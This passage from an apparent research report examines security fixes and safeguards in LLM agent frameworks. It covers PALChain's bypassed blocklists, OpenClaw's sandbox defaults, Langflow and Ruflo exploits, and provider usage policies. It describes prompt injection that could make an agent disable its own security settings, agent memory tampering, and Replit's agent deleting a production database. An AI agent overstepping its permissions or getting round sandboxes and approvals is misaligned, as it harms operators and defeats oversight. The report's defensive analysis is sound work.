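In 17 of the 43 failures, developers had only issued a warning or moved the code to an experimental package, so the dangerous code still worked as before. In another 24, they had added sanitisation that attackers could bypass. The other two fixes had removed, replaced or isolated the risky code without relying on sanitisation. Developers used those three strategies 49 times, so these strategies have a much better record, although developers may have chosen them mainly for flaws that were easy to fix that way.

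Sanitisation also worked in most cases (69 of 93). Some checks have a clear right answer. For instance, software can determine where a file path leads and refuse anything outside the permitted folder.

Checks on code or commands written by a model are much harder to get right. Model-to-tool flaws account for 24 of the 43 failed fixes, although the dataset contains only 52 such flaws. If developers tried to fix all 52, 46% of those attempts failed, compared with 18% (19 of 107) for other kinds of flaw. The real difference is probably larger, because most of the ten flaws that developers acknowledged but did not try to fix were also model-to-tool flaws.

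Wang and colleagues studied a broader range of LLM software and found a lower failure rate. They found fixes for 300 of the 529 flaws they studied and judged 24 of those fixes (8%) ineffective. They also counted 34 recurring flaws, including one in LlamaIndex where a filter failed.

Shen and colleagues' failure rate of 27% may be so much higher than Wang and colleagues' 8% for several reasons. Wang and colleagues included software for training models and storing data, where few flaws depend on a model's output. Shen and colleagues counted warnings as attempted fixes, and without the 17 failures that involved no change to the dangerous code, their rate falls to 18% (26 of 142). Wang and colleagues also seem to have counted a fix as failed only if somebody reported the flaw again, which would miss failures that nobody has noticed.

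### PALChain's three blocklists

PALChain, a component of LangChain, is a well-documented example of sanitisation that failed repeatedly. It answers reasoning and arithmetic problems by having the model write a Python program and then running it. At first, PALChain ran these programs without checking them. In July 2023, GitLab's *CVE-2023-36258* (2023) reported that an attacker could use PALChain to run any code.

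The developers responded with a blocklist. GitLab's *CVE-2023-44467* (2023) reported in October that attackers could bypass it, and GitLab's *CVE-2024-27444* (2024) reported the following February that they could also bypass the improved version. The table combines these dates with the code changes that Shen and colleagues reproduce.

| Advisory | What PALChain blocked beforehand | What the developers added |
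|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Nothing | A check that bans imports by default and blocks four named functions |
| October 2023 | Imports and four functions | A fifth function |
| February 2024 | Imports and five functions | Eight attributes (built-in properties of Python objects) |

Each change dealt with the attacks people had already reported. After several rounds, a LangChain developer retitled a proposed change because the team could not claim that it would stop attackers from running code. The developer wrote that approaches that filter out forbidden elements are "impossible to guarantee". The February advisory nevertheless lists only versions of the experimental package before 0.0.52 as affected, so a scanner that compares version numbers would treat 0.0.52 as safe.

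The developers must have kept patching PALChain after moving it to the experimental package, because the October 2023 advisory already places it there. Shen and colleagues, however, present the move as the last step. When LangChain announced the package, it said people could use it to contribute new ideas without others mistaking them for production-ready code. A note in PALChain's code now warns users that they need a specially sandboxed environment to run it safely.

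### Why listing forbidden operations gives no guarantee

An attacker can get past a blocklist that misses even one route to a dangerous function. Developers mostly learn about missing routes one at a time, from reports. A new version of the language or of an installed library may also add routes, even if the application hasn't changed.

A more sophisticated filter would not fully solve this problem, because no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether that program will ever perform a given action. A filter can still be safe if, like an allowlist, it rejects every program that it can't show to be harmless, but it will then reject some harmless programs too.

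Shen and colleagues argue that a strict allowlist would defeat the purpose of an open-ended agent. That is true of an agent that writes and tests software, but less clear for PALChain, which was built for reasoning and arithmetic. Microsoft's allowlist for Semantic Kernel permits arithmetic, and a somewhat longer list might have covered much of what PALChain needed. PALChain's developers would also have had to limit running time, since a program that uses only permitted operations can still run forever.

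Shen and colleagues recommend splitting broad tools into narrower ones. A data analysis agent, for example, could have separate tools for fetching data, processing it and drawing charts, instead of one tool that runs any code. The charting tool would need no network access. The processing tool might still have to run code written by the model, so this approach reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

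Filters on shell commands have the same weakness as filters on Python. *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (SC Media, 2026) reports an Adversa AI survey in which only one agent's filter stopped every attack the researchers tried.

### A flaw that databases listed as fixed

Consumer Reports, a US organisation that tests products, wanted to let people ask questions about its product ratings in ordinary English. One of its prototypes used a LangChain agent in which the model writes Python to analyse a table of data. This agent was another LangChain component that had moved to the experimental package. Consumer Reports' *Who's Verifying the Verifier* describes what happened when the organisation asked the security firm Include Security to review the design.

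The US National Vulnerability Database recommended upgrading to LangChain 0.0.325 or later to address the component's CVE. The reviewers read the code and found that it still ran whatever Python the model wrote. A function whose name suggested that it sanitised the model's code only tidied the formatting, for example by removing spaces and the word "python" from the beginning.

An early fix stopped some of the reported attacks but not others, and other developers pointed out that it was incomplete. People proposed a restricted version of Python, a container, and running the code in WebAssembly. Three of these discussions went quiet, and a bot closed them before anyone had agreed on a solution. Finally, a developer made a change labeled as deprecating the component (marking it for retirement), but it moved the code to the experimental package, where it remained fully exploitable.

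The database entry was narrowly correct, because the code was no longer in LangChain's main package. But a developer who used the component from its new location still had the flaw, even though the public record suggested otherwise. Snyk, which maintains its own vulnerability database, gave similar advice, but the demonstration attack on its website still worked against the latest code.

A study of repairs that relied on the fixed version in a CVE record would count this flaw as repaired, even though reading the code, as Include Security did, shows that it was not. Consumer Reports reconsidered whether it needed the model to write Python at all and began trying other designs.

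### Why maintainers decline to fix a flaw

Shen and colleagues quote developers from MetaGPT, Langflow and LlamaIndex on why they were reluctant to change their software.

MetaGPT's developers worried about losing functionality. MetaGPT is an agent that writes programs and has to run them to test them. A user might reasonably ask for a program that cleans up a computer, and MetaGPT would have to delete files to test it. Responding to a report about code execution (CVE-2024-23750), one developer called the report reasonable in a sense but added that "there is always a tradeoff between security and functionality".

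This is a good argument against a filter, which cannot tell a wanted deletion from an unwanted one. It is a weaker argument against isolation, because a test program in a container can delete test files without touching anything the user cares about. Shen and colleagues consider containers suitable for code that makes no lasting changes to the system, and most software tests fit that description. Somebody would still have to decide whether the container can connect to the internet, since some of the tested programs will need to. The developers gave no reason for not acting on at least two other MetaGPT flaws. GitLab reports that they had not responded to early warnings about either, although attack code is public for both.

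Langflow's developer did not think isolation would help either with CVE-2024-42835, which concerns a tool that runs Python. The developer wrote that no update to the tool would be worthwhile for security, since even a sandbox has "too many ways to escape", and argued that administrators should understand the danger and not let clients run code. According to Snyk's *Arbitrary Code Injection Affecting langflow package* (2024), the flaw has no fixed version.

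Some evidence supports the Langflow developer's position. IBM's testers found containers that provided very little isolation. Shen and colleagues add that a service with millions of users can't realistically start a new container for every session. A container is also little use when the agent's job is to make lasting changes, for example to a company's database. But an imperfect sandbox is still useful if it is set up well, because an attacker must find another flaw to escape it, and many won't. The advice to keep untrusted people away from the tool also doesn't address indirect prompt injection, because a trusted employee may ask the agent to read a stranger's document.

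LlamaIndex's developers had a reasonable case for making downstream developers responsible for the unchecked database commands in CVE-2024-23751. Downstream developers choose the database account and know which tables are confidential, information that LlamaIndex's developers don't have. Refusing every command that changes data would also break applications that are supposed to change data.

The framework's developers could still have chosen a safer default, such as refusing changes unless the downstream developer allows them. They would have to write that code only once, whereas without it every team that uses the framework has to notice the danger and deal with it separately. This default would not stop anyone reading confidential tables, so the downstream developer would still have to restrict the account.

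LlamaIndex's developers later acted less strictly than their statement suggests. They fixed both the later flaw that let a model-written command create files on a server (CVE-2024-12911) and an SQL injection flaw in an add-on for financial questions. GitLab's *CVE-2024-12909* (2025) places the second fix in a branch called "stale_packages", which suggests that the developers were no longer maintaining the add-on.

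Vulnerability databases also have conflicting entries for the disputed LlamaIndex behaviour. Snyk published an advisory in January 2024 but later withdrew it, saying it "was deemed not a vulnerability" (Snyk's *SQL Injection* (2024)). The NVD record, last modified in June 2025, still lists the same behaviour as critical, with a score of 9.8 out of 10. One company could therefore get a critical alert while another running identical software gets none, because their scanners use different databases.

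### Can AI agents write the fixes?

If lack of time keeps developers from making better repairs, AI coding agents might help. Ma and colleagues tested five automated repair systems with four models each. Each system received a description of a flaw and the vulnerable code. A patch succeeded only if it built correctly, blocked several variants of the attack and left the software's normal functions working. The test supplied malicious model output directly, so it measured only whether the surrounding software handled that output safely.

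On average, the combinations repaired 25.8% of the 41 flaws where the attack required the model to act, and 36.6% of other flaws in LLM software.

| What the model's output does | Flaws | Most repaired by any combination |
|---|---|---|
| Runs as code | 20 | 15 |
| Runs as a database query | 7 | 2 |
| Chooses a privileged action or fills in its details | 7 | 2 |
| Appears on a page without sanitisation | 4 | 1 |
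| Passes through faulty code that interprets it | 3 | 3 |

The best result for database queries and privileged actions was two out of seven (28.57%). An earlier version of the paper reported the same percentage as the best success rate on prompt injection flaws, but it used a broader definition and a different set of cases.

The agents did best when the dangerous step was easy to find, such as a single line that runs code. They did worse when they had to decide which of the model's actions to allow. The developers' own patches for these 41 flaws were also larger, with a median of 43 changed lines, compared with 14 for the other flaws.

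It is less certain that the model's involvement makes these flaws harder to repair. Their odds of a successful repair were about 42% lower than for the other flaws, but only 22% lower when Ma and colleagues adjusted for all their other factors together, including programming language, severity and year of disclosure. They give no margin of error for the 22% figure, so chance could explain the remaining difference.

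The choice of model made a large difference. The repair system OpenHands fixed three of the 41 flaws with GPT-4o, an older model, and 22 with GPT-5.2-Codex. Without the five combinations that used GPT-4o, the average fix rate rises from 25.8% to 31%. Newer models would probably do better, so the absolute figures are already dated.

The failed patches resemble the human failures that Shen and colleagues describe. The most common kind left the software working but still open to attack, and another common kind stopped the attack but broke a legitimate feature. In the LlamaIndex case, where a command could create files, one agent blocked dangerous words in the model's SQL. Its filter also rejected harmless queries that contained one of those words, for example as a column name. The human developers avoided this by having the database check what each command would do.

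In ChuanhuChatGPT, whose chat window displayed unsafe web code, an agent added a check where the program prepares ordinary messages, but some messages took a different path and skipped it. The human developers instead restored sanitisation at the last step before display, which every message must pass through.

A successful repair by an agent cost between about $0.07 and $10, so developers can afford to try one on every report. They still need tests for both the attack and the feature, because a patch that passes only one kind of test may leave the vulnerability open or break the feature.

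## Are the safeguards switched on and the fixes installed?

A sandbox works only if it is running, and a fix works only once the operator has installed it. About 70% of the agent projects that run commands have some form of sandboxing in their repositories, but it may not be running in an operator's copy. That depends first on the default settings, because operators have to know about a setting before they can change it.

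### What an agent may do before anyone changes a setting

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) used public documentation to compare 21 widely used agent products and frameworks as of April 2026, and sorted their default settings into four groups.

| Default | Before the user changes anything | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Open | The agent may do anything, and the user has to add limits | Aider, which has no sandbox |
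| Partial | Common actions run at once, and riskier ones need approval | Claude Code; Cursor, which edits files freely but asks before shell commands |
| Closed | The agent stays within narrow limits until the user widens them | Codex, which has no network access; Gemini CLI; Copilot CLI, which needs permission for each folder |
| Tiered | Different layers have different defaults | OpenClaw; Amazon Bedrock |

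These groups are rough. Codex counts as closed although it can act without approval inside its sandbox. The paper's open defaults include Cursor's Auto-Run and a Copilot CLI mode that skips all approvals, but users have to turn both on.

Wang and colleagues blame open defaults for every public incident in their collection. They name only one, in which Replit's agent deleted a production database in July 2025. Elsewhere they attribute it to a sandbox that granted too much access. One incident with two explanations is weak evidence that open defaults cause more accidents. The simpler argument against open defaults is that nothing stops a fooled agent unless the user added a safeguard beforehand.

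Claude Code's current documentation fits the "partial" label. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, the agent can read and search files without approval. Anthropic also explains that the program enforces the permission rules, whereas instructions in a prompt or a project's instruction file influence only what the model tries to do. A user who writes "never delete anything" in the instruction file may believe they have switched on a safeguard when they have only made a request to the model. Wang and colleagues found that five of the policy mechanisms in the products they studied also rely on the model's compliance.

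Default settings also need protection from files that come with a project. Cursor and GitHub Copilot both had flaws that let an agent rewrite its own settings. In Claude Code, a project's settings files cannot turn on auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions for the user. Anthropic says the program uses its built-in default if a project's settings files specify auto mode.

### How approvals loosen a strict default

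Suppose the shop's agent asks the manager to approve a £5 refund, and the manager clicks "always allow". If the software records this as permission to use the refund function, the agent could next refund £500 without asking. If the software records the exact order and amount, the permission is safe but almost useless, because the same refund should never happen twice.

Lasting permissions of this kind were the most common way to reduce the number of requests in the products that Wang and colleagues studied, and they usually only accumulate. None of the products showed users how far the agent's permissions had grown during a session. Wang and colleagues say that users rarely take permissions back, which is plausible, but they had not yet done any user studies. They also say that only Cursor's administrator policy and OpenClaw let anyone narrow an agent's scope, but their appendix lists Claude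 Code as allowing this too, and Anthropic documents a command for revoking access.

Some products use a sandbox instead. The software automatically approves actions that stay inside the sandbox and asks the user only about those that would reach outside it. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that this cut Claude Code's approval requests by 84%. With fewer requests, users have more time to read each one. But a badly configured sandbox lets through actions that a person would previously have seen.

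### OpenClaw's sandbox is still off by default

OpenClaw had many safeguards when Eykholt and colleagues reviewed its code in February 2026. Its owner had to approve new devices and the people who could give the agent instructions in group chats. Containers could isolate its tools and browser. An audit checked the settings against a list of rules, and the malware service VirusTotal scanned skills. OpenClaw had also announced formal verification, a mathematical check of the design, for several components, but had withdrawn the details.

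The main session, however, ran outside the sandbox by default. The agent typically had all the privileges of the computer's user and could reach its own code and settings. Eykholt and colleagues warned that an injected instruction could, in theory, make the agent disable its own security features. Rapid7 reports a similar flaw in versions before 2026.4.20, in which a manipulated model with access to one of the owner's tools could permanently change protected settings, including the sandbox policy.

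A September 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Configuration* still lists the sandbox as off by default. When someone turns it on, by default its container has no access to the network or the agent's normal workspace and cannot alter its own system files. OpenClaw nevertheless calls the sandbox "not a perfect security boundary". The central program always runs outside it, and the owner can let chosen commands run outside too.

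In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that none of 104 OpenClaw configuration files from 88 public GitHub repositories enabled sandboxing. However, 49 of the files were templates and only 14 came from active deployments, and private installations may differ.

Published advice can make users think the default settings protect them more than they do. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) says that since version 2026.3.31, commands run in the sandbox automatically if a suitable environment is present. OpenClaw's later documentation contradicts this. The claim may come from misreading a rule that sends commands to an already running sandbox. Wang and colleagues' "tiered" label also makes the defaults sound stricter than they are, because it assumes a sandbox that most new users won't have.

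OpenClaw has reasons for its choice. A personal assistant can't do much without network access or its owner's files, and users have to install extra software before the sandbox will run. The project also assumes that one trusted person controls the installation. According to OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*, a paired Mac that runs any command without asking follows the default model and is "expected behavior, not a bug". For shared installations, the February release notes in *npm openclaw 2026.2.24* advise sandboxing every session.

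Trust in the owner does not cover indirect prompt injection, however.

### Settings that are hard to understand together

Eykholt and colleagues also worried about how complicated OpenClaw's policies were. Rules could apply to the whole installation, one agent, one session or one tool, and the system for deciding which rule took priority was elaborate. An audit can detect a setting that is always dangerous, but not a valid setting that does something the user didn't intend.

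The August release added a simpler choice. Each session can now have one of four modes, which OpenClaw's *Session permission modes* describes.

| Mode | Files | Who decides about commands that are not already permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | Can read the session's folder | Nobody, because the software refuses all commands |
| Ask me | Can read and change the session's folder | A person |
| Auto-review | Can read and change the session's folder | An LLM, which can allow, refuse or ask a person |
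| Full access | No limit | Nobody, because the software runs all commands |

Read-only mode is a strong safeguard for OpenClaw's own tools. According to OpenClaw's *Policy as code*, a read-only session doesn't include the editing tools, so the model can't misuse them. Auto-review has the usual weakness of an LLM reviewer, although a person decides after three refusals in a row.

The modes add to the older controls, which still apply. A new session normally has no mode and inherits the general policy for running commands. OpenClaw's *Permission modes* lists five options for that policy. The computer also has its own approvals file, and whichever of the policy and the file is stricter usually applies. One exception is that an administrator's explicit choice of full access overrides the file. Three further controls are the sandbox, the list of permitted tools and the permission to run commands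 outside the sandbox. OpenClaw provides commands that display the combined result, and an operator would be unwise to rely on any single setting without running them.

### Defaults that became stricter, and some that became looser

Several OpenClaw defaults have improved this year. The January release in *github openclaw/openclaw v2026.1.8* closed the agent to direct messages from strangers. By September, the tool behind the flaw that Rapid7 describes could no longer change settings, and the agent had to request changes through a separate tool. A person must approve these changes in a restricted session, but most go ahead without a prompt in a session with full access. OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* also ties each approval to the exact command, so an attacker can't get approval for one command and substitute another.

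Other protections were later relaxed or removed:

- In March, the release notes in *npm openclaw 2026.3.31-beta.1* announced that OpenClaw would block plug-ins by default if its scanner found dangerous code. The September documentation says that OpenClaw no longer does this. Operators can write an installation policy of their own.
- In September, the tool that applies changes to files could write only inside the workspace by default. The November documentation says that it can write outside the workspace unless the user restricts it.
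- NVD's *CVE-2026-32046* (2026) classifies one setting of the sandboxed browser as an insecure default, because it turned off the browser's own internal sandbox. GCVE lists version 2026.2.21 as the fix. By September, OpenClaw was again turning off the internal sandbox in every case, on the grounds that containers lack features it needs. The container still surrounds the browser, but there is one layer fewer.

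A developer may have good reasons for each change, but an operator who checked the defaults in spring and then installed every update could have lost protections without changing any settings.

Updates can also leave old permissions in place. Sessions that predate the August release and have no mode keep their previous general policy. OpenClaw tells operators to run a repair command before resuming some older sessions, because the new version no longer reads the command restrictions stored with them. An operator who installs the update but skips the repair may lose a restriction.

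The number of fixes is itself a burden. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* counts 602 OpenClaw advisories from 31 January to 15 May 2026, nearly six a day. Operators didn't need a separate update for each one, because one release can fix many flaws, but few could have read every advisory. Relying on CVE alerts instead can delay a fix by weeks. The NVD published the browser flaw on 20 March, four weeks after the date in the fixed version's number.

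### Reachable servers and exploitable servers

An internet scan can show that a server responds to requests from strangers. An attacker can exploit it only if it also has a flaw or accepts a harmful request, and only if it gives access to something of value.

*ASTELD* (2026), a paper that classifies agents, repeats reports that about 500,000 OpenClaw installations were reachable from the internet in late March 2026, and that more than 15,000 of them were exploitable through known flaws that let an attacker run code. This is the closest available proxy for missing updates, and it suggests that about 3% of the reachable installations lacked important fixes.

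Both numbers are uncertain. *ASTELD* also gives 500,000 as the total number of running installations, which would mean that nearly all of them are exposed to the internet. That is hard to believe, because OpenClaw's central program accepts connections only from its own computer by default, according to an advisory published by GitLab. If the scans counted some installations twice, or counted decoys, the true share without fixes could be well above 3%. It could also be lower, because scans often rely on the version number, and some outdated installations will have settings that block the attack.

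Because the agent accepts only local connections by default, most owners of reachable installations, or whoever set them up, must have opened them deliberately, presumably to use the agent from elsewhere. A safe default doesn't help if it blocks something many users want and the easiest workaround is unsafe.

Censys, which scans the internet, gives a more detailed count for MCP servers in *MCP Servers on the Internet*. On 28 April 2026, it asked every MCP server it could find to list its tools.

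| What the servers offered | Services |
|---|---|
| A valid answer to an MCP request | 12,520 |
| At least one tool | 11,379 |
| Direct access to a database | 1,056 |
| Control of the computer, such as running commands | 687 |
| A tool named plainly for running commands | About 90 |
| Tools for taking or managing payments | 9 |

Censys didn't run any of the tools, so these services are reachable but only potentially exploitable. A server may list its tools to anyone but require a password to use them. Censys also inferred most of the categories from the tools' names. It hopes many of the database servers are templates with no real data, and 43% of all the services had exactly the same set of tools as at least one other. Some are probably traps for attackers, most likely including one server that appeared to expose a company's production keys across 18 computers.

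The risk is still considerable. If only one in ten of the 687 services that offer control of a computer accepted commands from strangers, anyone could control about 69 computers without exploiting a flaw in the code or using prompt injection.

The scan provides little evidence about trends or updates. The count had passed 21,000 by 6 May, but Censys had begun scanning only on 24 April and was still finding existing servers. Censys also reports that 89.4% of the services used the "latest" version of the protocol, dated March 2025, but its table includes two later versions. An MCP server normally replies with the version the client requests, if it supports that version, so the 89.4% may mainly reflect which version Censys' scanner requested.

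### Langflow: from fix to attack

Attackers have repeatedly exploited Langflow, a platform for assembling agents from ready-made parts. One critical flaw, CVE-2025-3248, let anyone who could reach a Langflow server run code on it without logging in. The project released the fix, version 1.3.0, on 31 March 2025. On 5 May, CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities with confirmed attacks. Operators who still had not updated were open to those attacks even though the fix had been available for five weeks.

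A second critical flaw, CVE-2026-55255 (severity score 9.9), followed in 2026. It let anyone with an account run other users' workflows. Administrators can't control who runs code if the software doesn't check who owns a workflow, though Langflow's maintainers have argued in another case that administrators should have that control.

*30 Days of Agent CVEs* (Callahan, 2026) reports that the security company Sysdig saw attacks from 25 June and that CISA listed the flaw on 7 July. An organisation that waited for CISA's listing before acting would have been exposed for at least 12 days. The attackers combined this flaw with another that let them run code, and collected keys for LLM services and Amazon's cloud. Agent platforms are attractive targets because they store credentials for every service their agents use.

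Some of Callahan's other details are unreliable. Callahan calls this the first agent platform in CISA's catalogue, overlooking the 2025 entry. Callahan also dates the disclosure to between 6 and 11 July, which would mean attackers knew of the flaw before the public did. But Callahan dates the disclosure of a flaw in another platform, Ruflo, to the same week, and that flaw had been public since 30 June. The Langflow date may therefore be wrong too, so it is unclear whether Langflow's operators could have installed a fix before the attacks began.

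Updates are less of a problem for hosted services. Callahan cites two flaws in LangGraph, an agent framework from the makers of LangChain, that exposed some self-hosted installations but did not affect the company's managed service. Organisations that host their own software may have less time to install fixes. In a directive of 10 June 2026, CISA warned that attackers' use of AI may shorten the time between the release of a fix and the exploitation of the flaw.

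### Ruflo: what a patch leaves behind

Ruflo, formerly called Claude Flow, is an open-source platform that runs groups of agents for the coding tools Codex and Claude Code. Researchers at Noma Security found that an attacker could take full control of a Ruflo installation without logging in. The flaw, CVE-2026-59726, has the maximum severity score of 10. According to SC Media's *Maximum severity vulnerability in Ruflo AI platform allows memory tampering* (2026), an attacker could steal the keys for LLM services, read users' conversations and alter the agents' memory.

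Noma disclosed the flaw on 30 June 2026, and Ruflo released a fix within 24 hours. The fix made a locked-down configuration the default, which is better than a warning in the documentation because it protects new operators who don't know about the danger. Whether it helps existing installations depends on whether the update replaces their current settings, which OpenClaw's August release did not always do.

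Even a complete fix does not undo an earlier attack. An agent's memory is stored text, such as facts about a project or a user's preferences, that the software adds to later prompts. An update replaces the program but normally keeps this text, because users would object to losing it. If an attacker has altered a note about which actions need approval, the repaired agent will still read the altered note. Stolen keys also keep working until somebody cancels them.

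SC Media therefore lists three further steps: replace the keys, check the memory for tampering, and rebuild the containers from a clean copy. Checking the memory is probably the hardest, because a false note can look like a real one and the agent may have written new notes based on it. Restoring an older copy of the memory would help if the operator kept one and knows when the attacker got in.

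## Can safety measures depend on downstream developers?

Most of the safeguards described so far protect against attackers. Model providers also ask developers to prevent harm that can occur without an attacker, such as wrong medical advice or the unfair rejection of a job applicant. Both kinds of protection depend on the same developers and operators, so their security record may indicate how reliably they will apply safety measures.

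### What providers require and what they only recommend

Developers who build on Anthropic's or OpenAI's models agree to a usage policy, and the provider can cut off their access if they break it. Developer guides contain more detailed advice, but developers can ignore most of it without breaking any agreement.

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. Its strictest rules cover advice and decisions about individuals in eleven areas, including medicine, law, credit and employment. A qualified person with the authority to change the model's recommendation must review it before anyone relies on it. The person affected must also be told that AI produced it. Anthropic waives the review for a few decisions entirely in the person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim in full.

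Anthropic has other rules for models that control equipment that could injure someone. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment itself, or a controller that doesn't depend on the model's output, must enforce limits such as those on speed or force. The NCSC's David C recommends this kind of fixed limit for LLM integrations in general, but Anthropic requires it only for physical equipment.

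OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit developers from automating high-stakes actions without human review in areas such as housing, insurance and migration. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) told developers to lower the safety settings only if their use required it, and warned that Google might review applications with looser settings.

The table compares these duties with the advice in OpenAI's *Safety best practices* and Anthropic's policy.

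| Measure | Contractual duty | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | Anthropic and OpenAI, for high-risk uses | OpenAI: review outputs wherever possible, especially code |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | Anthropic, for chatbots and agents that talk to the public | |
| Filtering | All three forbid developers to bypass the provider's own protections | OpenAI: use its free moderation service or build a filter |
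| Limits on what the model can do | Anthropic, for dangerous equipment | OpenAI: narrow the range of inputs and outputs |
| Adversarial testing | None | OpenAI: try to break the application, including by prompt injection |
| Monitoring | None | OpenAI: send an identifier for each user, so that it can trace abuse |
| Incident reporting | None | Both: tell the provider about problems. OpenAI: give users a way to complain |

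Very little of this is compulsory for the online shop. Refunds are not among Anthropic's eleven areas, and a £20 refund is unlikely to count as a high-stakes action under OpenAI's policy. If the shop used Claude, it would have to tell customers they were dealing with AI and would be responsible for its agent's compliance with the rest of Anthropic's policy. Neither provider's usage policy would require the shop to cap refunds, restrict the agent's database account or run code in a sandbox.

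Providers also have limited means of checking compliance. OpenAI used to review applications before launch. According to its changelog, it stopped making developers wait for approval in October 2022 and dropped the registration requirement two weeks later, relying instead on automated and manual monitoring. Monitoring can detect forbidden requests, but it can't easily show whether a doctor read an answer before the patient did.

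### When the developer runs the model

An open-weight model is one that people can download and run on their own computers. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* warns that attackers could retrain such a model to remove its refusals, and that OpenAI could not then add protections or revoke access. In some contexts, developers "will need to implement extra safeguards" to match the protection that OpenAI builds into its hosted service.

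If the shop switched from a hosted model to an open-weight one, it would keep any training the model had to refuse harmful requests. It would lose the provider's filters and abuse monitoring, and nobody could suspend its access if the agent caused harm. The GitHub assistant that Eykholt and colleagues tested ran on self-hosted open models, so no outside model provider could have noticed the attack.

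Developers don't have to build every replacement themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* presents an open-weight classifier for unsafe content, intended for cases where speed matters less than accurate labels with explanations. The classifier may suit a forum that reviews posts after publication better than a live chat where a customer is waiting. The developer still has to host it, connect it and decide what happens when it flags something.

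### From security safeguards to safety measures

A recommended measure can protect the public only if the developer knows about it, can afford it, implements it correctly, and applies it to every route by which the model could do harm. Someone must also switch it on and keep it working as the software changes.

Even modest losses at each of these six steps add up. If 90% of the developers who reach each step got through it, about 53% of products would end up with a working measure. If 80% did, about 26% would. The security figures can't simply be used in this calculation, because they come from different groups of projects.

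Some measures serve both security and safety. A sandbox limits the damage whether an attacker has hijacked an agent or the agent has misunderstood its task. When Replit's agent deleted a production database, for example, narrower permissions could have prevented the loss. The security evidence therefore applies directly to sandboxes, permissions and approval steps, but mostly by analogy to measures such as content filters and review by a doctor.

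| Step | Evidence from security | Evidence about other safety measures |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Many software producers are unfamiliar with a major new security law | No survey, but the rules change often |
| Affordable | Approval or access checks are more common than sandboxes | No survey, but the cost of human review grows with use |
| Applied to every route | In most agent projects, a check in one mode may be missing in another | One documented case of a measure that developers must add to each route |
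| Correct | More than a quarter of attempted fixes failed | Analogy only |
| Enabled | OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default | Developers can lower some safety settings, but nobody has counted how many do |
| Maintained | Attackers exploited Langflow after a fix was available | Analogy only |

A 2026 survey by OpenSSF and Linux Foundation Research found that 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a larger share than the year before. The survey is cited in *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) by Greenbone, which sells security products. Developers can know about safeguards without knowing about this law, but those who miss a law with fixed deadlines may also miss a change in a provider's policy.

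Those policies change often enough to affect what developers must do. OpenAI's changelog has 14 entries since February 2021. According to Anthropic's *Usage policy update*, the 2025 version of its policy applied the high-risk requirements only to consumer-facing outputs. A company that used Claude to rank job applicants for its own recruiters could reasonably have concluded that it was exempt. The current policy explicitly covers ranking applicants, so the same company now needs a qualified reviewer.

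Developers may find safety measures harder to afford than security measures. Most of the work on a sandbox is in setting it up, whereas human review takes time for every recommendation. At three minutes each, reviewing 1,000 recommendations a day would take 50 hours, or about seven full-time reviewers. A company that adopted AI to save staff time will be tempted to shorten the reviews, even though the policy requires them to be meaningful.

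OpenAI's user identifier is the documented case of a safety measure that developers must add to each route separately. It doesn't carry over between OpenAI's programming interfaces or between sessions. A developer who adds voice calls to a text chatbot has to supply the identifier again, or OpenAI can't use it to trace abuse on those calls to one person. OpenAI recommends the identifier but does not require it.

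### Reasons to doubt the comparison

Published vulnerabilities over-represent failure, so the failure rate of their fixes is a poor basis for a forecast. This bias is less of a problem for the surveys of agent projects, which started from a list of projects rather than a list of flaws. How much partial adoption matters also depends on the harm. Adoption by 70% of developers would be a considerable success for a measure that only has to reduce the average number of bad answers, but the other 30% would matter much more if a single unprotected product could do very serious damage.

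Security practice may also improve as the field matures. Cobalt's customers, for example, fixed a larger share of their high-risk AI findings than they had a year earlier. But developers don't automatically apply old lessons to new software. SQL injection was among the most common flaws that TrendAI's researchers confirmed in MCP servers, although developers had long known how to prevent it. Waiting for practice to improve is especially risky for safety measures if models gain new abilities faster than developers learn to control the old ones.

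The hardest objection to assess is that companies may take safety duties more seriously than security advice. Hospitals and banks have qualified staff, professional liability and procedures for checking decisions, so Anthropic's requirement for a qualified reviewer may only match what they already do.

Companies outside regulated sectors may take safety less seriously than security, because a security breach often exposes a company's own data, whereas bad advice mainly hurts the person who follows it. No study has compared how developers treat the two. The most plausible guess is that regulated firms will do better on safety than the security record suggests, and that small developers outside regulated sectors will do no better.

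### Harm without a vulnerability report

Missing safety measures may also be harder to correct than missing security safeguards. A CVE can alert everyone who runs software with a known security flaw. But if a chatbot gives unsuitable medical advice because nobody reviews its answers, there may be no vulnerability to report, since the software is working as its developer intended.

Security also relies on outsiders to find mistakes, but they have less freedom to look for safety failures than for security flaws. OpenAI's policy forbids "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic's forbids trying to bypass a product's guardrails without the company's permission. Both companies run programmes that authorise some testing, and OpenAI recommends that developers test their own applications. But a researcher testing a third party's chatbot may need permission from both the chatbot's developer and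 the model provider. Even if she gets permission, the developer may reject her report, because most of the vendor policies that mention jailbreaking exclude it.

Some corrections will come by other routes, such as user complaints, journalists' investigations, and warnings from providers that monitor requests. Anthropic's disclosure rule helps because people who don't know that AI produced a decision are unlikely to report it as an AI failure. But all of these routes depend on somebody noticing the harm, and a patient who receives plausible but wrong advice may never notice. A lack of reports is therefore even weaker evidence of good safety practice than of good security practice.

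### Moving the work away from developers

If many developers won't apply a measure correctly, someone else can do part of the work or give them stronger reasons to do it.

| Remedy | Effect on the developer's task | Cost in flexibility | Who gains control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure defaults | The measure works unless someone turns it off | Some legitimate uses need extra configuration | Framework maintainers |
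| Ready-made sandboxes | The developer doesn't have to design the isolation | Some tasks need access that the sandbox denies | Suppliers of the sandbox |
| Enforcement by the provider | The measure works without the developer's help | The provider may block legitimate requests | A few model providers |
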